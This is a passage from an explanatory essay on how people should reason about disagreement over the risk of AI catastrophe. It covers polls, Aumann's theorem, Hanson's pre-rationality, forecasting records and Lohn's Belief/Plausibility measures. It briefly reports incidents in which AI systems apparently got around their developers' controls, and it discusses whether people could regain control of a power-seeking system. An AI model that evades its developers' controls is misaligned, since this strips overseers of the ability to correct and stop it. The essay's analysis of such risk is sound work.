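Polls of the public cover more people, but they don't isolate the effect of the incidents well. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed just before the incidents became public thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk. The combined 37% isn't directly comparable with the earlier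 27%, because "likely" and "a significant risk" are different claims. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably accept the second and reject the first.

Comparing answers to the same question over time is fairer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of Americans in September said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, the three-point rise could easily be chance. The question also covers harms such as lost jobs, and the first incidents were already public by August.

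The same news may also have affected political groups differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are concerned about this possibility, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44%. Much else happened in those three years, so we can't attribute all of the change to the incidents. Liberals and conservatives may hold different auxiliary beliefs, perhaps about whether companies will fix such problems without being forced to, or people may adopt the views of their own political side.

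Even a large change in stated beliefs may not affect what people do. Of the voters in Jain's survey who thought extinction was likely, almost none named AI as one of their two most important issues. If Ana wants Ben to support stricter testing, she may not need to change his estimate at all, because a 1% chance of catastrophe might already be enough for him.

### Misusing the diagnosis

Saying "You just have a high prior" can be a way to avoid answering someone's argument. Suppose Ana explains why she expects nobody to notice a dangerous AI system in time, and Ben replies only with this. He may be right about her prior, but he hasn't said whether her explanation is any good. His own 1% estimate also depends on a prior, so his remark gives neither of them a reason to prefer it to Ana's 20%.

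Ana can ask him which belief he means and whether he accepts her steps. If he accepts them, they can discuss the belief. If he doesn't, he still needs to say what is wrong with them.

Shin passes on a more specific version of the charge from a New York Times article. Some people believed that AI would cause an existential catastrophe long before it was as advanced as it is now. The recent incidents therefore can't be why they first believed it, but they may still have had good reasons. Someone who predicted, before it had happened, that AI systems would get around their developers' controls deserves some credit when the prediction comes true.

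Bregman (2026) argues in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that the people with the frightening views have been right for ten years, while those who called AI a con or a bubble have been repeatedly wrong. He used to think that young researchers who worked on rogue AI were wasting their talent. Trusting people with a good record is reasonable when you can't check their arguments, but that record proves less than he suggests. Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve has earned trust about the speed of progress, but nobody has a track record on whether people could regain control of a dangerous system.

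People also explain away each other's views by pointing to motives. *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) claims that everyone who tells that story is selling something. Hinton says nearly the opposite, that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in telling people it won't go rogue. Motives matter when Ben has to take someone's word for a claim. A salesman would praise his product whether or not it was good, so his praise has a likelihood ratio near 1. But if Ben can check a step himself, it doesn't matter who profits from it.

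The opposite mistake is to treat everyone who disagrees as confused. The Nation's headline calls sceptics "deniers", but the columnist in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution accepts what happened in the incidents and finds it disturbing, without accepting many of the predictions of doom. Critics make the same mistake when they dismiss worried people's concerns as science fiction without asking which step in the reasoning is wrong.

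If Ana believes that Ben would agree with her if he understood her case, she will take each objection as a sign that he needs another explanation, and nothing he says can count against the case. When he asks why people couldn't remove the system from the computers, she will explain again how it gets into them and won't notice that she left out a premise.

It is safer to let Ben say what divides them. If he says it is the last step, Ana should answer him on that step, even if she suspects the real reason is twenty years of accounting software. He may be wrong about the reason. But if he accepts her answer and his estimate doesn't change, they will both have learned that he was wrong, and he will probably be more willing to talk about the software.

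## When experts disagree on questions that cannot soon be tested

Suppose Ana and Ben have talked for months and found no step in the argument they disagree on. They have traced their estimates of 20% and 1% to different priors, and nothing that happens this decade is likely to show who was right. A theorem from 1976 and a later argument about where priors come from make it harder to justify ending the discussion there, as many people would, on the grounds that reasonable people can have different priors.

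### What Aumann proved

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. *Common knowledge* means that both people know both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

An honest credence is evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both started at odds of 1:9 on some claim. Ana then saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and Ben saw unrelated evidence with a ratio of one half. Ana announces 31% and Ben announces 5%. Each knows the other's starting odds, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was without seeing it, and both arrive at odds of 2:9, or 18%. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

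The proof uses the common prior in one step. What Ana and Ben commonly know leaves a set of situations open. Because Ana's credence of 20% is common knowledge, it must be 20% whatever her private information is within that set. Her credence given only the common knowledge is an average of these credences, so it is also 20%. By the same reasoning, Ben's is 1%. But people with the same prior must have the same credence given the same information, so 20% would have to equal 1%. If their priors differ, their credences given the common knowledge can differ too, and there is no contradiction.

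Hanson gives a more everyday version in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Ana predicts that Ben's estimate next week will still be too low, and she tells him so. If they share a prior and reason perfectly, he will take her warning into account, so she can no longer expect his estimate to be too low. Real people often make predictions like Ana's about each other, and they are usually right.

The theorem also needs more than a common prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his conclusion doesn't mention. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both revise it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that both learn only truths. Lederman's examples show that relaxing any one of these lets people with a common prior keep disagreeing openly.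 The first is especially doubtful in practice. Ana can rarely be sure whether Ben's 1% reflects evidence she lacks or a different starting point, so she doesn't know how far to adjust her own estimate.

### Hanson's argument about where priors come from

Ana and Ben say they don't share a prior, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to rule out this way of avoiding the theorem.

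He starts from the fact that every prior has a cause. If you learned that you believed fleas sing only because an experimenter had altered your brain to give you odd beliefs, you would have good reason to drop the belief. So people need a way to reason about the causes of their priors. Standard models of belief don't provide one, because they treat everyone's prior as fixed and known to all.

Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage. He imagines Ana before she has any prior, uncertain both about what will happen and about which priors she and Ben will receive. Her credences at that stage are her *pre-prior*. He then requires that once she learns who received which prior, her pre-prior gives the same answers as the prior she got:

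q(E given that Ana has prior p₁ and Ben has prior p₂) = p₁(E)

Here q is Ana's pre-prior and E is any event, such as an AI catastrophe. Hanson calls this condition *pre-rationality*.

Ana has the worried prior, so her pre-prior must give a catastrophe a 20% chance given that she received it. If she and Ben had received each other's priors, she would have the calm prior, so her pre-prior must give a catastrophe a 1% chance in that case. Ana therefore has to believe that a catastrophe is 20 times as likely if she got the worried prior as if Ben did.

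That could be true if the real danger from AI had somehow shaped her prior and not his, but not if chance decided between them. Suppose Ana happened to inherit a gene for pessimism. Genetic inheritance has nothing to do with AI, so a catastrophe is equally probable whichever gene she got, and the condition would require 20% to equal 1%. Ben likewise has to believe that his calm reflected the real danger and her worry didn't. If they want to keep different priors, they must disagree about where those priors came from.

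Hanson doesn't think upbringing helps. Children copy the attitudes of the adults around them, but he finds nothing in standard theories of culture to suggest that some children are better at picking out the true ones.

Ben might object that he learned to expect slow change during his twenty years at the firm with the old accounting software. In Hanson's framework, what he learned there is information, not part of his prior, so he can tell Ana about it and she can take it into account. The difference in their priors is whatever would remain after they had shared everything they had ever learned. It might be a cautious temperament, or a tendency to find one description of the future simpler than another. Neither has an obvious reason to think their own temperament is the better guide to AI.

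### Is pre-rationality a real requirement?

The computer engineer Wei Dai answered Hanson with an example that Abram Demski retells in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. The robot can know how its belief was chosen and still obey every law of probability. To be pre-rational as well, it would have to believe that the programmer's coin predicted how other coins would land, which is absurd.

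Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, agrees that the robot breaks no law of probability, but he still thinks something is wrong with it. He imagines cosmic rays occasionally altering another robot's beliefs. If that robot were well designed, it could repair the damage once it saw evidence of a hit. Learning that a coin flip set your beliefs seems to call for a similar repair.

In *Reflections on Prerationality*, Dai also complains that Hanson doesn't explain how to become pre-rational. Ana and Ben would face this problem if they decided their difference was due only to chance and agreed to compromise. They could average their percentages and get 10.5%, or average their log-odds and get 4.8%. Pre-rationality doesn't specify which average to use or whose priors to include. Hanson allows that the average attitude of the human species might be acceptable, but a commenter on Demski's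 post objected that the species is an arbitrary group.

Hanson replied that nobody should expect a complete recipe for being rational, and that he had only proposed one more constraint. Demski finds this reasonable for a first proposal. John Nash, for example, defined his equilibrium in game theory without explaining how players would reach it. But Demski thinks it would count against the idea if nobody ever found a way to become pre-rational.

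Dai also objected that the argument proves too much. Chance shaped people's values as well as their beliefs, so the same reasoning seems to require everyone to have the same values. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world and shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the person who holds them. The line between beliefs and values can be blurry, but an AI catastrophe is clearly an event in the world, so his answer works for Ana's and Ben's credences.

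Demski's own main doubt is about the pre-prior. Ana was never in the state Hanson imagines, and it isn't clear why a rule about credences nobody has ever held should constrain the ones she holds now. But she can still ask, without a pre-prior, whether some accident of birth could have left her with a credence of 1%, and what she would say about AI then.

Demski contrasts Hanson's view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky holds that nobody can justify a belief by an endless chain of unbiased steps, so a bias somewhere in a prior's history isn't enough reason to abandon it. This is a good reply to someone who would throw out every prior with a flawed history. It is less convincing if Ana and Ben both accept that the same accident made their priors differ and neither has any other argument for their own.

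### Can the same evidence support two credences?

*Permissivism* is the view that a single body of evidence can make more than one credence fully rational. If it is true, Ana and Ben could both be fully rational despite disagreeing. Its opponents accept what Lederman calls the Uniqueness Thesis, on which, if a credence is fully rational for someone with certain total evidence, anyone with the same total evidence and a different credence is less than fully rational.

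One argument for permissivism relies on Aumann's theorem. Scientists who have argued for decades, or jurors who have deliberated sincerely at the end of a long trial, may know each other's opinions and still disagree, yet it seems harsh to call any of them irrational. If rational people had to share a prior, the theorem would appear to rule out such cases, so perhaps they don't have to share one. Lederman defends uniqueness by replying that the scientists may share a prior while one of the theorem's unstated assumptions fails. Open disagreement among experts about AI therefore doesn't prove that the evidence permits both views.

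Lederman also considers a moderate kind of uniqueness, on which people with similar training share a prior about their own subject. This is plausible for two cosmologists who studied together. It applies less well to AI risk, where the people giving estimates include machine learning researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters.

Even if permissivism is true, it may not help Ana and Ben. The evidence might permit anything from 4% to 8% and still rule out both 20% and 1%. If the evidence permits both, Ana still has no reason to think her figure is more accurate than Ben's. She may be entitled to keep it, but knowing that both advisers are entitled to their figures is little help to a minister who has to act on their advice.

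Experts who trace their dispute to different priors may therefore be rational to go on disagreeing, but they still have more to discuss. They can ask how each of them arrived at their prior, and much of the answer will be information they can share.

### When evidence brings priors together

Enough evidence ends most disagreements about priors. Suppose Ana expects a bent coin to land heads 80% of the time and Ben expects 20%, each about as firmly as if they had already seen ten tosses. After ten new tosses with six heads, Ana expects 70% and Ben expects 40%. After 1,000 new tosses with 600 heads, she expects 60.2% and he expects 59.6%.

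David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general version of this in 1962. According to Miller and Sanchirico's *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996), if two people with different priors revise their forecasts as they watch the same sequence of events, their opinions about the future will converge, provided they agree on which events are possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact condition. If Ben gives some probability to every event that Ana does, Ana should be certain that their forecasts will eventually become arbitrarily close. If the reverse is also true, Ben should be certain of it too.

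The condition excludes people who rule out a possibility entirely. If Ben put the chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly zero, no evidence could change his estimate, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, so it might not happen within anyone's lifetime.

Moreover, it guarantees agreement only about future observations. Ana and Ben could agree on what next year's safety reports will look like and still disagree about whether the systems are dangerous. To agree about the danger, they also need to know how the reports depend on it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even slight uncertainty about this dependence can leave people disagreeing widely after infinitely many signals.

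A simplified example shows one way this can happen. Every month, an inspectorate publishes a report on AI that is either alarming or reassuring. Ana and Ben are both 99% sure that 60% of the reports will be alarming if a catastrophe is coming, and 40% if one isn't. After many years, the share of alarming reports settles at 50%, which neither expected.

Ana thinks a 50% share of alarming reports is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, because companies would try to tone down bad news. Ben thinks it is three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, because inspectors like to exaggerate. Ana's estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore rises from 20% to 43%, while Ben's falls from 1% to 0.3%. Further reports only confirm the 50% share, which they both already accept, so their estimates never get any closer.

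The question of AI catastrophe is much more like the inspectorate case than the coin case. People disagree about what incidents and test results mean, often because of auxiliary beliefs that this evidence does little to settle. They also have only decades to observe what happens.

Some parts of the dispute, such as how quickly AI improves, are more like the coin. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, to forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved.

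The two groups also gave similar answers about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Yet in the same spring, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about half the experts'. The superforecasters expected very capable AI slightly sooner than the experts did, so their lower estimate can't come from expecting slower progress.

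### Does a good record show whose priors are better?

If nobody can test the main question soon, a record on smaller questions might show whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to learn this from its 2022 tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

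| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

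Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the results probably share a cause, since AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3.

Over all the resolved questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because the questions also covered subjects where change was slow. For example, the experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Ben's belief that large changes come slowly would have hurt his forecast on the mathematics olympiad but helped on hydrogen.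 Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others, so neither Ana nor Ben can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

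We should expect such a weak link partly because short-run questions about AI mostly test its abilities, which are only part of the case for catastrophe. If Carlsmith had been certain of his first premise, that people will be able to build the relevant systems, and had changed nothing else, his overall estimate would have risen only from 5.1% to 7.9%. An olympiad medal is very weak evidence about whether such systems would seek power or people could stop them. Faster progress would matter much more to someone whose low estimate depended on a late date, as Ben's did when he expected AI to displace humans only in 2450.

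Forecasters still find AI progress hard to predict. On 20 April 2026, the record on METR's benchmark of software tasks was 1.5 hours, meaning that the best AI model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert that long. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what the record would be at the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two.

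The superforecasters were the more cautious group in 2022, but they now expect faster progress on this benchmark than the experts do. Their median date for eight-hour tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. This suggests that they learned from their mistakes about AI's abilities, though nobody has yet been able to learn in the same way from a mistake about catastrophe.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answers will show who is good at forecasting five to eight years ahead, but the Bostrom question is also about what AI can do, so its answer won't show whether people can control AI.

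### What a decision-maker can do

A minister who has to decide on AI policy now can't wait for Ana and Ben to agree. She could use the median of many forecasts, which in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That is a good reason not to rely on a favourite expert. But this evidence comes from short-run questions, and a median doesn't show why the forecasts differ.

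It is better to give a policymaker the range of estimates and the reasons behind it. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says that people in policy debates usually assume the risks are large enough to matter but seldom say what probability they are starting from. With published forecasts to refer to, they can say that they are more worried than the experts and explain what they think the experts missed. Karger also thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a number from strangers on the internet, and easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision. A useful briefing might therefore put the risk between 1% and 20%, and add that the advisers agree about the speed of progress but disagree about whether people could regain control of a dangerous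 system.

The minister can then check whether the disagreement affects her decision. Suppose stricter testing is justified if the risk is above 0.5%, and a halt to training the largest models is justified only if it is above 10%. Ana and Ben both support the testing, so she can require it without settling their dispute. She needs to know who is right only if she is considering the halt.

She could also ask them different questions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers don't have to add up to 100%, and whatever remains is ignorance. Lohn calls the support for a claim *Belief*, and what remains after subtracting the support against it *Plausibility*. The probability is then

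support for ÷ (support for + support against)

Lohn shows that two groups could have exactly the same Belief in a catastrophe even though their probabilities differ 250-fold. Ana and Ben might be in a similar position:

| | Support for (Belief) | Support against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5% | 2% | 97.5% | 98% | 20% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 49.5% | 50% | 50.5% | 1% |

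Here they agree completely on how strong the case for a catastrophe is, so the minister should ask Ben what he counts against it. If he mentions the slow pace of past change, she can ask whether he has evidence that AI will follow the same pattern or has simply always expected it to. If he has only expected it, he should move much of his 49.5% into the column for ignorance, which will raise his probability of a catastrophe.

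These measures become less useful when an analyst combines several experts' assessments into one figure. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Both rules also assume that the experts' assessments are independent, which they aren't if both experts have read the same articles. Lohn acknowledges these problems, and also that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief and Plausibility. The minister would probably learn more from Ana's and Ben's separate answers than from a combined figure.
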